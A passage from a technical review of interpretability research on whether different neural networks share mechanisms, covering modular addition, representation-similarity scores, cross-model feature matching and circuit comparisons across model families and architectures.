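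This is strong evidence against the idea that ordinary attention adds the angles by itself, but weaker evidence that the networks are the same. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recomputed the two original measures, neither always separated the networks with uniform attention from those with ordinary attention. They conclude that the two kinds are very close under all metrics, yet they label the difference in gradient symmetry "very strong" in their own table. They also found that a few neurons in the ordinary-attention networks respond directly to $a + b$, as the clock algorithm predicts. A reasonable reading is that the networks called clocks mostly use the pizza algorithm, with some of the multiplication that the clock algorithm requires.

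The second paper also relies on measurements of activations, so it directly supports a claim about geometry. The earlier experiment intervened on the networks by cutting them down to one circle, and they failed in different ways.

### Group composition: a family with varying members

Modular addition is a special case of group composition, in which the model has to combine two actions into one. For example, the model may receive two ways of reordering five objects and have to name the single reordering that has the same result as doing one after the other. There are 120 such reorderings. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained MLPs and Transformers on seven groups of actions, with four random starts each, and proposed one algorithm for all of them:

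1. Turn each action $a$ into a matrix $\rho(a)$, chosen so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining actions.
2. Multiply the two matrices to get $\rho(a)\rho(b) = \rho(ab)$.
3. Give each candidate $c$ the score $\mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(ab)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big)$, where $c^{-1}$ undoes $c$ and the trace $\mathrm{tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

If $c$ is the right answer, the product of the two matrices is the identity matrix, which has the highest possible trace. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the score is $2\cos w(a+b-c)$, twice the clock logit.

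Each group has a fixed list of basic sets of matrices, known as irreducible representations, and a network can use any selection from the list. Chughtai and colleagues found that all their networks fitted the algorithm but that the selection varied. They trained networks on the reorderings of five objects in 50 runs that differed only in the random start. The networks most often used two representations, but some used more, and the聽selection was not always the same. One of the six non-trivial representations never appeared. Transformers consistently learned fewer representations than MLPs despite having more parameters.

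Chughtai and colleagues call this evidence for weak universality, in which models share underlying principles but implement them somewhat arbitrarily. It counts against strong universality, in which similarly trained models all develop the same features and circuits. A researcher could therefore use an account of one network to decide which kinds of parts to look for in another, but would still have to check which ones are present.

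However, the family itself is in dispute. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment on reorderings of five and six objects and found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices, apart from the trivial case of multiplying by 1 or −1. In their account, many neurons test whether a particular object ends up in a particular position. Such a neuron adds one number from each input, and the sum is zero exactly when the combined reordering puts, say, object 5 in position 1. The reorderings that pass one test form a coset, and with enough of these tests the network can identify the combined reordering.

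Most of the original evidence fits both accounts. For example, the trace scores rise and fall with the number of cosets that the right answer and a candidate share. To tell the accounts apart, Stander and colleagues replaced the networks' activation function, which turns negative numbers into zero, with the absolute value. Under the original function, a neuron gives the same output for a negative sum as for zero, so on the coset account the change should make the neuron's test for zero more precise. Across 128 trained networks, accuracy stayed perfect and the loss fell, which the matrix account does not predict.

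In both accounts, something recurs across random starts, but the accounts differ on what it is. Any mistake in the analysis of the first model therefore carries over to a claim about many models. If the same pattern fits two algorithms in every network, finding it in 50 more does not show which one the networks use.

### Trott's axes and the comparison with brains

Neuroscientists have long dealt with a similar problem, because no two brains match cell for cell. They still generalise about human or rodent brains, by classifying cells according to their genes, shape, connections, firing rate and development, and they keep revising these classifications. Trott proposes five axes for comparing circuits in language models in the same spirit:

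- **Functional:** whether the circuits do the same job, for example whether removing each one changes behaviour in the same way.
- **Developmental:** whether they appear at similar points in training.
- **Positional:** whether they lie at a similar depth. Unlike a head's number within its layer, the layer itself is not arbitrary.
- **Relational:** whether they have a similar internal structure and similar connections to other circuits.
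- **Configurational:** whether their weights have similar properties, such as their relative position in the space of possible weights.

Induction heads do well on the first four. As far as Trott knows, nobody has tested them on the fifth.

Trott applied the framework to heads that attend to the previous token, in four sizes of Pythia model with nine random starts each. Among models of the same size, these heads emerged at very similar points in training. The timing was also similar between sizes, although in larger models the heads emerged earlier, developed faster and ended up more specialised. These results concern where the heads attend, and Trott notes that an intervention would be needed to establish what the heads do. All the models come from one family.

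Two models can match on one axis and differ on another, and the result on a single axis can depend on the test. Clock and pizza networks, for example, match functionally when compared by their accuracy on ordinary sums, but not when compared by which sums they get wrong after damage. The comparison with brains is also limited, because members of one species share genes that guide how their brains develop, which is a reason to expect corresponding parts. A Transformer and a Mamba model may share little more than their training data and the task of predicting text.

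### Whether the choice of level is arbitrary

Whether two networks share a mechanism depends on how closely one describes them. McCracken and colleagues connect this to the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis: what problem a system solves, how it solves it, and how its physical parts carry out the solution. The modular addition networks all solve the same problem. Whether they solve it in the same way depends on whether "the same way" means combining waves of several frequencies or adding angles exactly as a clock does.

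The right level of description depends on its purpose, because descriptions at different levels support different predictions. A researcher who wants to read a number from a network's activations needs to know only whether the network represents numbers as points on a circle. One who wants to predict which sums a damaged network will get wrong needs to know how strongly its logits depend on the distance between the inputs. Copying a change to particular weights from one network to another requires a much closer match, down to the frequencies and neurons involved.

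The choice of abstraction level can become arbitrary if researchers move to a more abstract one whenever two models differ. "Both networks compute the sum" is true of any two networks that solve the task, and a good abstract description has to rule something out. The description based on the Chinese remainder theorem does this by predicting that the number of frequencies grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. The prediction held for networks that learn their own number vectors. But McCracken and colleagues report that networks with fixed input vectors and one hidden layer learn every available frequency. For a modulus of 59, that means 29 frequencies, while other networks need only a handful.

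The geometric version rules out less. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues suggest that networks learn either one universal shape or a linear projection of it. The universal shape is a torus, which keeps both inputs separate, and the disc used by the pizza algorithm is one of its projections. But a projection can discard information needed for the task. On the 12-hour clock, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 are different points on the torus but the same point on the disc, so a network that uses the disc needs a second circle to tell them apart.

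## Shared representations and features

For most tasks, nobody can write out a language model's algorithm as researchers tried to do for modular addition. Comparisons of large models therefore often start with activations, which are easier to measure. Researchers give two models the same inputs and compare their activations, either for a whole layer at once or one feature at a time. The results are evidence about whether the models have similar geometry or matching features, which are two of the weaker claims described as a shared mechanism.

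### Comparing layers of different widths

A layer's representation of an input is the vector of activations it computes for that input. One model's vectors may have 768 numbers and another's 4,096, so they cannot be compared entry by entry. The usual solution is to compare how each model relates the inputs to one another. For $n$ inputs, each model has an $n \times n$ table $K$, where $K_{ij}$ is the dot product of its vectors for inputs $i$ and $j$. The table's size does not depend on the layer's width, so tables from different models can be compared directly.

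Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures how well two such tables match:

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\langle \bar K_A, \bar K_B \rangle}{\|\bar K_A\|\,\|\bar K_B\|}$$

The bars mean that the calculation first subtracts each neuron's average over the inputs. The top of the fraction multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, and each norm is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. CKA is 1 if the tables are proportional. Rotating a model's activation space or rescaling it evenly does not change the score.

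Suppose model A has one neuron, with activations −1, 0 and 1 for a cat, a dog and a car. Model B has two neurons, with activations (−1, 0.5), (0, −1) and (1, 0.5). All averages are already zero, so the tables are

$$\bar K_A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ -1 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \bar K_B = \begin{pmatrix} 1.25 & -0.5 & -0.75 \\ -0.5 & 1 & -0.5 \\ -0.75 & -0.5 & 1.25 \end{pmatrix}$$

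The matching entries give a sum of 4 and the norms are 2 and 2.5, so CKA is 4/5 = 0.8.

Nearest-neighbour overlap ignores the sizes of the distances. For each input $i$, it takes the $k$ closest other inputs in each model, $N_k^A(i)$ and $N_k^B(i)$, and calculates the share that both sets contain:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_k^A(i) \cap N_k^B(i)|}{k}$$

For example, a one-neuron model might place four inputs at 0, 1, 3 and 6. The table compares this model with two other one-neuron models, using $k = 1$.

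| Positions in the other model | Overlap | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 10, 12 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 0, 1, 3, 20 | 1 | 0.88 |

In the first comparison, the third input's nearest neighbour changes from the second input to the fourth. In the second comparison, every input keeps its nearest neighbour, although the last input is much further away. CKA is almost the same in both cases, so two studies may differ simply because they used different scores.

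### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known claim based on such scores. It proposes that networks trained with different objectives and on different kinds of data are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where the prisoners see only shadows of real things. The paper also gives theoretical reasons to expect convergence, such as the idea that the more tasks a network must perform, the fewer representations will work for all of them.

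Their first measurement covered 78 vision models that differed in architecture, training objective and dataset. They grouped the models by how many tasks from a standard set of vision tests each could handle, then measured nearest-neighbour overlap within each group on photographs of places. The more capable models had more similar representations, while those of the weak models varied.

The second measurement compared vision models with language models, using Wikipedia images and their captions. It tested whether images that were neighbours in the vision model had captions that were neighbours in the language model. Language models that predicted text better shared more neighbours with the vision models. The overlap was higher for CLIP models, which train on images and text together, and fell after fine-tuning on image classification. Longer, more detailed captions also raised the overlap.

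The highest overlap was only 0.16 out of a maximum of 1. With 1,024 image-caption pairs and 10 neighbours for each, the two models shared an average of 1.6 neighbours, compared with about 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a sign of major differences, and acknowledged that images and text may contain different information, which would limit how similar the representations can become.

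### Scores that rise by chance

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) argues that part of this apparent convergence is an artefact of model size. CKA should be near zero for unrelated activations, but it is higher when the number of inputs is limited, and the excess grows with the width of the model relative to the number of inputs. Depth also raises scores, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. A model with more layers offers more pairs, so the highest score rises even if no layers are related.

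Their remedy is to shuffle the inputs of one model, so that each image is paired with the wrong caption, and repeat the whole calculation many times, including the search for the best layers. The threshold $\tau$ is a value that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. The calibrated score is

$$s_{\mathrm{cal}} = \max\left( \frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\; 0 \right)$$

Suppose a small model has a score of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.25, while a large one has a score of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.40. The calibrated scores are 0.20 and 0.17, so calibration turns an apparent rise with size into a slight fall.

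Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Chance overlap is $k/(n-1)$ for every pair of layers, whatever their width, so calibration has little to correct. A version of CKA that responds only to short distances showed no similarity after calibration, which suggests that the models agree on which inputs are close but not on how close they are. The researchers therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which models converge on shared local neighbourhoods. They report little evidence for global convergence but do not claim to have ruled it out.

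Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the calibration may have removed the trend. The chance level of CKA varies between layers because it depends on how many directions a layer's activations effectively spread over. Taking the highest score before calibrating puts the threshold close to the highest chance level among all layer pairs, which may come from different layers than the highest real score. If that chance level grows faster with model size than the real score does, calibration removes or reverses the trend.

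They tested this in four families of language models, measuring the trend as the rank correlation between CKA and model size:

| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend held only in Pythia, where the real score grew faster than the threshold. When the researchers fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the calibrated trend kept its original direction in all four families.

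This is a good reason to doubt that calibration disproved global convergence, but it isn't strong evidence that global convergence occurs. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA comparisons include only three model sizes each, so neither trend can be statistically significant. The results also depend on how researchers prepare the activations. Huh and colleagues clip extreme values before scaling all vectors to the same length. With this method, Shi and colleagues found trends of 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap in the middle layers of BLOOMZ. Without clipping, the trends were −1.00 and −0.92, so even neighbour overlap, the supposedly robust score, can reverse.

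### Neighbours, distances and scale

Comparing CKA with neighbour overlap mixes two differences, because CKA covers all the inputs, not just close ones, and also depends on the sizes of distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) separated the two. Its global score that ignores the sizes of distances counts the links shared by two models' minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs.

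Across the same kind of vision and language pairs, tree overlap rose with model size much as neighbour overlap did. The researchers then required shared links to have similar lengths as well, giving each link the weight

$$w = \exp\left( -\frac{|\log d_A - \log d_B|}{t} \right)$$

where $d_A$ and $d_B$ are its lengths in the two models, after rescaling, and a smaller $t$ makes the test stricter. If the lengths differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 at $t = 1$ and 0.39 at $t = 0.1$. At $t = 0.1$ the average neighbour score kept 39% of its original value and the tree score 35%, and at $t = 0.01$ both kept less than 6%. Some fall is inevitable, because the weights can only lower a score. More tellingly, the rise with model size also flattened. You and colleagues conclude that models converge on relations between inputs, both locally and globally, much more than on distances.

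The local half of that conclusion is better supported than the global half. A spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of those two trees shared. Tree overlap therefore mostly measures the same thing as the local score. The other links matched more often than expected by chance, but the researchers could not establish that this agreement grows with model size.

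The neighbourhoods being compared become more local as the number of inputs grows. With 1,024 images, the nearest neighbour of a car may be any other vehicle, because the set contains nothing closer. With millions, the nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose for a vision model and a caption about the same make for a language model. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the set from 1,024 pairs to 15 million and found that the overlap for 10 neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. It stayed stable only when they let the number of neighbours grow with the dataset. They conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but organise the details within them differently. They also found that the overlap, which rises with language models' capability, levels off for recent models.

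Shi and colleagues correctly object that a fixed number of neighbours covers ever shorter distances as the dataset grows, so a falling score partly reflects a finer test, though identical representations would still pass it. In their measurements, each doubling of the dataset cut the median overlap by about a third for vision and language pairs, about 14% for pairs of vision models, and less than 1% for Pythia models that differed only in their random initialisation. So models with the same design and data share fine detail, while models trained on different kinds of data share mainly a coarse layout.

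### Matching features between Pythia and Mamba

A score for a whole layer does not identify what two models have in common. Wang and colleagues looked for individual features that match between a Transformer, Pythia-160M, and a state space model, Mamba-130M. The models are close in size, use the same tokenizer and were trained on the same dataset, so they differ mainly in architecture.

The researchers trained a separate sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the residual stream after each layer, 12 for Pythia and 24 for Mamba, with 24,576 features each. They then ran both models on a million tokens of web text and recorded when every feature was active. The score of a Pythia feature $i$ is its correlation with the best match among all Mamba features $j$:

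$$\rho_i = \max_j \; \mathrm{corr}(v_i, v_j)$$

Here $v_i$ and $v_j$ list the features' activations on all the tokens. If a Pythia feature's activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 2 and 4 and a Mamba feature's are 0, 0, 1 and 2, the correlation is 1, because it doesn't depend on the activations' overall scale.

As a baseline for the average score, the researchers measured how well features match when the architecture stays the same. They matched Pythia's features with those of a second Pythia trained from a different random initialization, and with those of new SAEs trained on the original Pythia.

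| Pythia-160M features compared with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Mamba-130M | 0.74 |
| Pythia-160M with another random start | 0.76 |
| The same Pythia with new SAEs | 0.81 |

Most of the shortfall from a perfect score of 1 appeared even when the language model stayed the same and only the SAEs changed. Retraining the model lowered the score by another 0.05, and changing the architecture lowered it by only a further 0.02. For more than 60% of Pythia's features, the best match in Mamba was about as good as the best match in the second Pythia. Matching features also lay at similar relative depths, so a feature in Pythia's sixth layer usually had its match around Mamba's twelfth. The paper reports that repeating the experiment with RWKV, another architecture, supported the same conclusion.

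The 0.02 probably understates the effect of architecture, because Mamba's 24 SAEs provide twice as many candidates as the second Pythia's 12, and a maximum over more candidates tends to be higher. Gröger and colleagues found the same problem with layers. But chance alone is unlikely to explain an average of 0.74, because the same search over the two models' neurons found almost no matches.

More than 30% of Pythia's features had a match with a correlation above 0.95. Those with correlations near 1 were mostly very simple, responding to a single token such as a punctuation mark, a digit or a word ending. These matches are unsurprising, since both models receive the same tokens. Features for more complex themes mostly scored between 0.3 and 0.8, often because the two features responded to the same theme but with different strength on particular examples. Most features scoring below about 0.2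 had no clear meaning. The researchers used GPT-4o to rate the features' complexity and found that simpler features tended to have better matches, both in Mamba and in the second Pythia. They warn that SAEs capture only some of a model's features, and that rare features the SAEs miss may differ more between models.

### From correlation to the induction circuit

A high correlation, like a probe's accuracy, does not establish that a model uses a feature. Suppose two models each have a feature that is active on French text, with identical activations on every token. Later layers in one model use the feature to choose French words, while those in the other use the preceding word instead. The correlation is 1, but removing the feature would change the output of only one model. The same applies to CKA and neighbour overlap, which also use only recorded activations. These scores also cannot show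 that two models use a feature for the same purpose or compute it in the same way.

Wang and colleagues intervened in one case, to find out how Mamba continues repeated text without the previous-token and induction heads that a Transformer uses.

The prompts had the form A B ... A, after which the model should predict B. The researchers used path patching with prompts in which another token replaced the first B, and worked backwards from the output:

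1. They patched the hidden state that Mamba carries forward, one layer at a time, just before the second A. Layer 17 had by far the largest effect, followed by layer 20, and most other layers hardly mattered.
2. They patched what enters layer 17's state at each position. Only the position just after the first B had a large effect.
3. They patched what that position receives from its neighbours. Both A and B mattered. They reach it through a short convolution, a step in each Mamba layer that mixes a token with the few tokens before it.

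Mamba thus stores A and B together in its state and retrieves B when A appears again. Wang and colleagues consider this the same algorithm as in a Transformer, since both models join a token to its predecessor and later look up the pair. However, a Transformer's induction head reads directly from the position of B, whereas Mamba writes the information into its state one token later, which the researchers call the "off-by-one" motif. Mamba could in principle write B without the delay, and they do not know why it doesn't. They saw the same delay in early work on sentences like the one about John and Mary.

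This is better evidence of a shared mechanism than the feature correlations, because changing the state changed the prediction. But the comparison covers only two circuit diagrams for one simple task, with no measure of how similar the circuits are. Joining a pair and looking it up later is also such a general description that many designs might fit it.

### Dictionaries trained on several models

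Matching separately trained SAEs has a built-in weakness, because two SAEs trained on the same activations already disagree. The average of 0.81 comes from one SAE design and one small model, so other designs may be more or less reproducible. An alternative is to train a single dictionary on several models at once. A crosscoder does this by giving each feature one activation $z_i$ but a separate direction $d_{i,m}$ in each model $m$. Training minimises

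$$\sum_m \|h_m - \hat h_m\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i \sum_m \|d_{i,m}\|$$

where $h_m$ is model $m$'s activation and $\hat h_m$ is its reconstruction. A feature with a long direction in both models counts as shared, and one with a direction of almost zero in one of them counts as specific to the other. Universal SAEs are similar, but they calculate the feature activations from one model at a time and use them to reconstruct the activations of all the models.

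This removes the need to search for matches afterwards, but it can make a concept that both models represent look specific to one of them. Suppose a concept adds a vector of length 2 to model A's activations and one of length 0.4 to model B's, and its feature has an activation of 1 whenever the concept is present. In each model, training sets the learned length $d$ to minimise $(b - d)^2 + \lambda d$, where $b$ is the true length. This gives $d = b - \lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda = 1$, the direction has length 1.5 in A and 0 in B.

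A dictionary may also make the opposite error and merge two concepts that merely tend to occur together, because training rewards it for describing both models with as few active features as possible.

### Universal neurons and the case for studying neurons directly

Researchers turned to SAEs largely because individual neurons seemed poor units for comparing models. In 2024 Gurnee and colleagues compared GPT-2 models trained from different random starts. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, only 1 to 5% of the neurons were universal, meaning they had a close counterpart in the other models, and these tended to lie at similar depths.

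In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire challenged the common view of neurons. He had helped to write *Zoom In*, the essay that stated the universality hypothesis and also described neurons that respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers explained these neurons by superposition, but Cammarata now thinks this evidence was misread. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, he now explains the neuron that responded to cats and cars by a V shape common to both.

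The main evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1, the image classifier in which researchers had found these neurons. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% were in a version with later improvements to the architecture and the same size and training data. For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata roughly estimates that 90% of neurons have one main function and another 7% have two related functions, counting positive and negative activations separately. He describes these audits as preliminary and says the exact figures depend on what counts as one function.

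A companion study by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, adds interventions on a newer Qwen model. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in its expert layers raised the model's loss by only 2.9%, so its performance depends mostly on the strong activations. Written descriptions of the neurons distinguished text that activates them from random text with 95% accuracy. Replacing a neuron's activations with ones simulated from its description reversed 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron. The researchers still found some neurons with several unrelated roles.

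Some researchers are unconvinced. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work internally. The companion study answers part of Potts's objection for one model, but describing single neurons well is far from explaining how they work together.

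Even if most neurons are easy to interpret, different models need not have the same ones. Cammarata trained versions of the image classifier across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that a small version might have one neuron for all cars, while a larger one has several for particular kinds of car. Suppose the small model's neuron is active on the 4% of images that show cars, and one of the large model's neurons is active on the 1% that show sports cars. If both neurons are either on or off, their correlation is only 0.49. Two neurons can therefore be clearly related despite a low correlation, and a search for one-to-one matches would miss the relationship.

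## Causal comparisons of circuits between models

Two models can have similar activations and still use them differently, so researchers have to run the same interventions on several models to compare their mechanisms. The results are easiest to interpret when the models differ only in size or amount of training, because any difference in the results then has few possible causes. Comparisons between model families and between architectures are more informative but harder to interpret.

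### One family at several sizes

The Pythia models suit the first kind of comparison because they come in many sizes, all trained on the same data, and their developers saved 154 checkpoints of each during a run of 300 billion tokens. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed the circuits for four simple tasks through these checkpoints, in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The tasks included indirect object identification (IOI), Greater-Than and subject-verb agreement. At each checkpoint, they used EAP-IG to find the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

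The same kinds of attention head appeared at similar times in models of different sizes. Most models had induction heads after about 2 billion tokens. Name movers, the heads that copy the right name to the output, emerged between 2 and 8 billion tokens, just before or while the models learned IOI. The individual heads were less stable. In Pythia-160M, one head in layer 4 became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. Late in training, the main head for continuing sequences such as "11, 12" lost that function and a head in layer 11 gained it, while the model's performance stayed about the same.

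Tigges and colleagues used path patching on three links of the IOI circuit to test whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads. For each link, they divided the effect of ablating the expected heads by the effect of ablating every component that could act at that point. For example, if ablating what the S-inhibition heads send to the name movers lowers the logit difference by 1.2, and ablating everything the name movers receive lowers it by 2, the score is 60%. Scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that act directly on the output. They did not shift suddenly when heads changed roles, and they were also high in the larger models.

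The circuits differed between models. The one in Pythia-160M had no duplicate token heads, while those in larger models did. The number of components in a circuit also rose with model size, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.9. The negative name mover heads in GPT-2 small lower the score of the right name, but their counterparts in Pythia mostly lower the score of the wrong one, which helps the model.

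This is good evidence that components in matching roles recur within the family. It is weaker evidence that the models share a single algorithm, because the researchers counted only heads that already behaved as the GPT-2 account predicts. A score of 60% confirms that such heads matter but leaves 40% unexplained. Tigges and colleagues also warn that the pattern may not hold in other families, or for harder tasks that more algorithms can solve. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) reports that, even for a single architecture, researchers rarely check whether a circuit reappears when they retrain the model.

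### Number comparison in three families

*Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* (Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026) compared six Transformers with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, four from the Qwen family and one each from Llama and Gemma. The models had to answer prompts such as "Is 1987 > 1923? Answer:" with "Yes" or "No". The correct answer to every clean prompt was "Yes", and the corrupted prompt swapped the two numbers to make it "No". All six models got at least 98% of 1,000 random comparisons right.

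The researchers patched each attention head's output at the last position from the clean run into the corrupted one. To look for the layer at which "Yes" and "No" prompts become distinguishable, they also used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which activations vary most, and plotted the residual stream along the top two.

| Model | Effects of the three strongest heads | Prompts separate after |
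|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.32, 0.28, 0.17 | 18 of 28 layers |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.37, 0.20, 0.07 | 25 of 36 layers |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.33, 0.17, 0.16 | 23 of 36 layers |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.22, 0.13, 0.12 | 19 of 28 layers |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.23, 0.09, 0.07 | 13 of 32 layers |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.08, 0.07, 0.07 | 18 of 42 layers (partly) |

In all four Qwen models, the prompts become distinguishable right after the layer that contains the strongest head, about two thirds of the way through the network. Bhardia and colleagues conclude that one or two heads there create the signal. Adding a head's main direction of variation to its output, or subtracting it, shifted the model's preference between "Yes" and "No" roughly in proportion to the amount added. In Llama and Gemma, the prompts are already distinguishable about 40% of the way through, well before the strongest head. The researchers therefore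 think the strongest heads in these models amplify an existing signal that many components produce together.

The difference in timing is clear, but other parts of the contrast are less so. Llama's strongest head has 2.6 times the effect of the next one, compared with 1.7 times in Qwen2.5-7B, so the head scores suggest a distributed computation only in Gemma. The Qwen models also resemble one another less than the paper's summary implies. In Qwen2.5-3B, an earlier head feeds both important heads, with effects of 0.15 and 0.10, and Qwen3-1.7B has a similar arrangement. In Qwen3-4B, the strongest listed path between heads has an effect of only 0.02.

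PCA can also miss a signal, because the heads may encode the comparison along a direction with little variance. Since every clean prompt has the answer "Yes", the heads may represent the answer rather than the relation "greater than". Prompts such as "Is 1923 < 1987?" would distinguish these possibilities.

### Different locations and different mechanisms

Two models can carry out the same algorithm with different parts, so the different locations do not prove that Qwen, Llama and Gemma use different algorithms. To show that two models use different algorithms, a researcher has to state the algorithms and find an intervention under which they would produce different outputs.

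One algorithm for comparing two numbers compares their first digits and moves on to the second digits only if the first ones are equal. Another estimates the size of each number and compares the estimates. Both answer "Yes" to "Is 5200 > 3900?" Suppose a researcher finds the activations that represent "the first digits are equal" and patches in their value from a prompt where that is true. The first algorithm would then compare 2 with 9 and answer "No". The second has no such variable, so a search for it should fail. If the patch changed the answer to "No" in Qwen but not in Gemma, with equally simple alignment maps, that would be evidence that the two models use different algorithms.

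Bhardia and colleagues did find one similarity across all six models, which is that patching the position of each number's first digit changes the output. But we can infer little about the algorithm from this, because two random four-digit numbers start with different digits in 8 out of 9 cases, so any method that works must depend on those digits.

The Llama model also tokenizes numbers differently. It splits a four-digit number into two tokens, while Qwen and Gemma use one token per digit, so Llama may be able to start comparing earlier. This difference cannot explain the early signal in Gemma. The study is a good reason not to expect a head-level circuit from one family to appear in another, but it does not establish whether the families compare numbers in different ways.

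### Arithmetic in digits and in words

Researchers can also compare circuits within each model and check whether the same relationship holds in many models. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model does better on number words when it uses the same neurons for them as for digits. They gave 13 models from six families 2,000 addition and subtraction problems in four formats. Median accuracy was 87.4% for digits, 36.4% for English number words, 17.9% for Spanish and 6.8% for Italian.

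They applied attribution patching to pairs such as "44 + 22 =" and "44 − 22 =", and measured how strongly the model prefers its own answer to the first problem over its own answer to the second. Using the correct answers instead would have picked out neurons that could produce them, even in a model that normally gets these problems wrong. A circuit here is the top 1% of MLP neurons at the last position of the prompt and does not include connections between them.

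On average, the digit circuit had an overlap of 0.145 with the English circuit, 0.078 with the Spanish one and 0.069 with the Italian one. An overlap of 0.145 means that roughly a quarter of the neurons in each circuit also belong to the other. Two random sets of neurons of the same size would overlap by about 0.005. Models with more overlap between the digit and English circuits were more accurate in English, with a correlation of 0.75. The correlation was 0.58 for Spanish and 0.47 for Italian, but the Italian result was not statistically significant.

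Because attribution patching only estimates the effect of an intervention, de Varda and colleagues also ran the intervention itself. They gave the model a problem with its signs reversed, such as "forty-four minus twenty-two", and overwrote the digit circuit's neurons with their values from "forty-four plus twenty-two". They then measured how far this patch restored the model's preference for the original answer. In 35 of 38 combinations of model and format, the patch restored more of that preference on problems the model normally solved (significantly so in 32). The relationship was much weaker for random neurons from the same layers.

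So neurons that the researchers found using digits do affect answers to problems written in words. The link between circuit reuse and accuracy is still a correlation, since a model that misreads "fifty-seven" might both engage the circuit weakly and get the sum wrong. A more direct test would be to put activations from "44 + 22" into the run on "forty-four plus twenty-two" and check whether accuracy rises. De Varda and colleagues also acknowledge that they measured which neurons the formats share, not what those neurons compute. The 13 models therefore share a relationship between reusing a circuit and succeeding, but the circuits themselves may differ from model to model.

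Gemma-2-2B does not use the same circuit for all addition problems written in digits. Sun sorted two-number additions into 64 types by the length of each number, from one to eight digits, and scored how important every connection in the model was for each type. The types fell into about five groups with similar scores. Problems with a longer first number formed one group and problems with a longer second number formed another, although the order does not affect the sum. Swapping the two lengths sometimes changed the model's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. All 64 types still shared some important connections. Two models could therefore appear to add differently only because researchers tested them on numbers of different lengths.

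### Associative recall across architectures

Mamba has no attention heads to compare with a Transformer's, but both architectures pass a vector for every token from one layer to the next. In *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) trained many small models of each of seven architectures from scratch and used these vectors to compare the architectures.

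The task was associative recall. The model reads a list of keys and values, then a key from the list, and has to give the matching value. After "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", the answer is 3. The lists in the main experiment had 32 pairs. To locate the mechanism, the researchers replaced the relevant key in the list (the first C) with another token, so that the model could no longer find the answer. They then restored the vector entering the second layer at one position and measured the probability of the right answer. Each position tests a different possibility:

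- **The key** (the first C). If restoring it works, the first layer has not yet moved the information, and the second layer does the rest.
- **The value** (3). If this works, the first layer has already copied the key to its value, and the second layer looks up the pair. Arora and colleagues call this induction.
- **The query** (the last C). If this works, the first layer has already retrieved the answer. They call this direct retrieval.

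The table gives the average probability of the right answer, in per cent, for the best model of each architecture. The Based architecture alternates short convolutions, which mix neighbouring tokens, with a form of attention that needs less compute. DeltaNet and Hyena are also alternatives to standard attention.

| Architecture | Original prompt | Key corrupted | Restored at key | Restored at value | Restored at query |
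|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 100 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.9 | 6.4 | 5.8 | 98.9 | 8.2 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 85.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 85.3 |
| Hyena | 29.9 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 29.9 |
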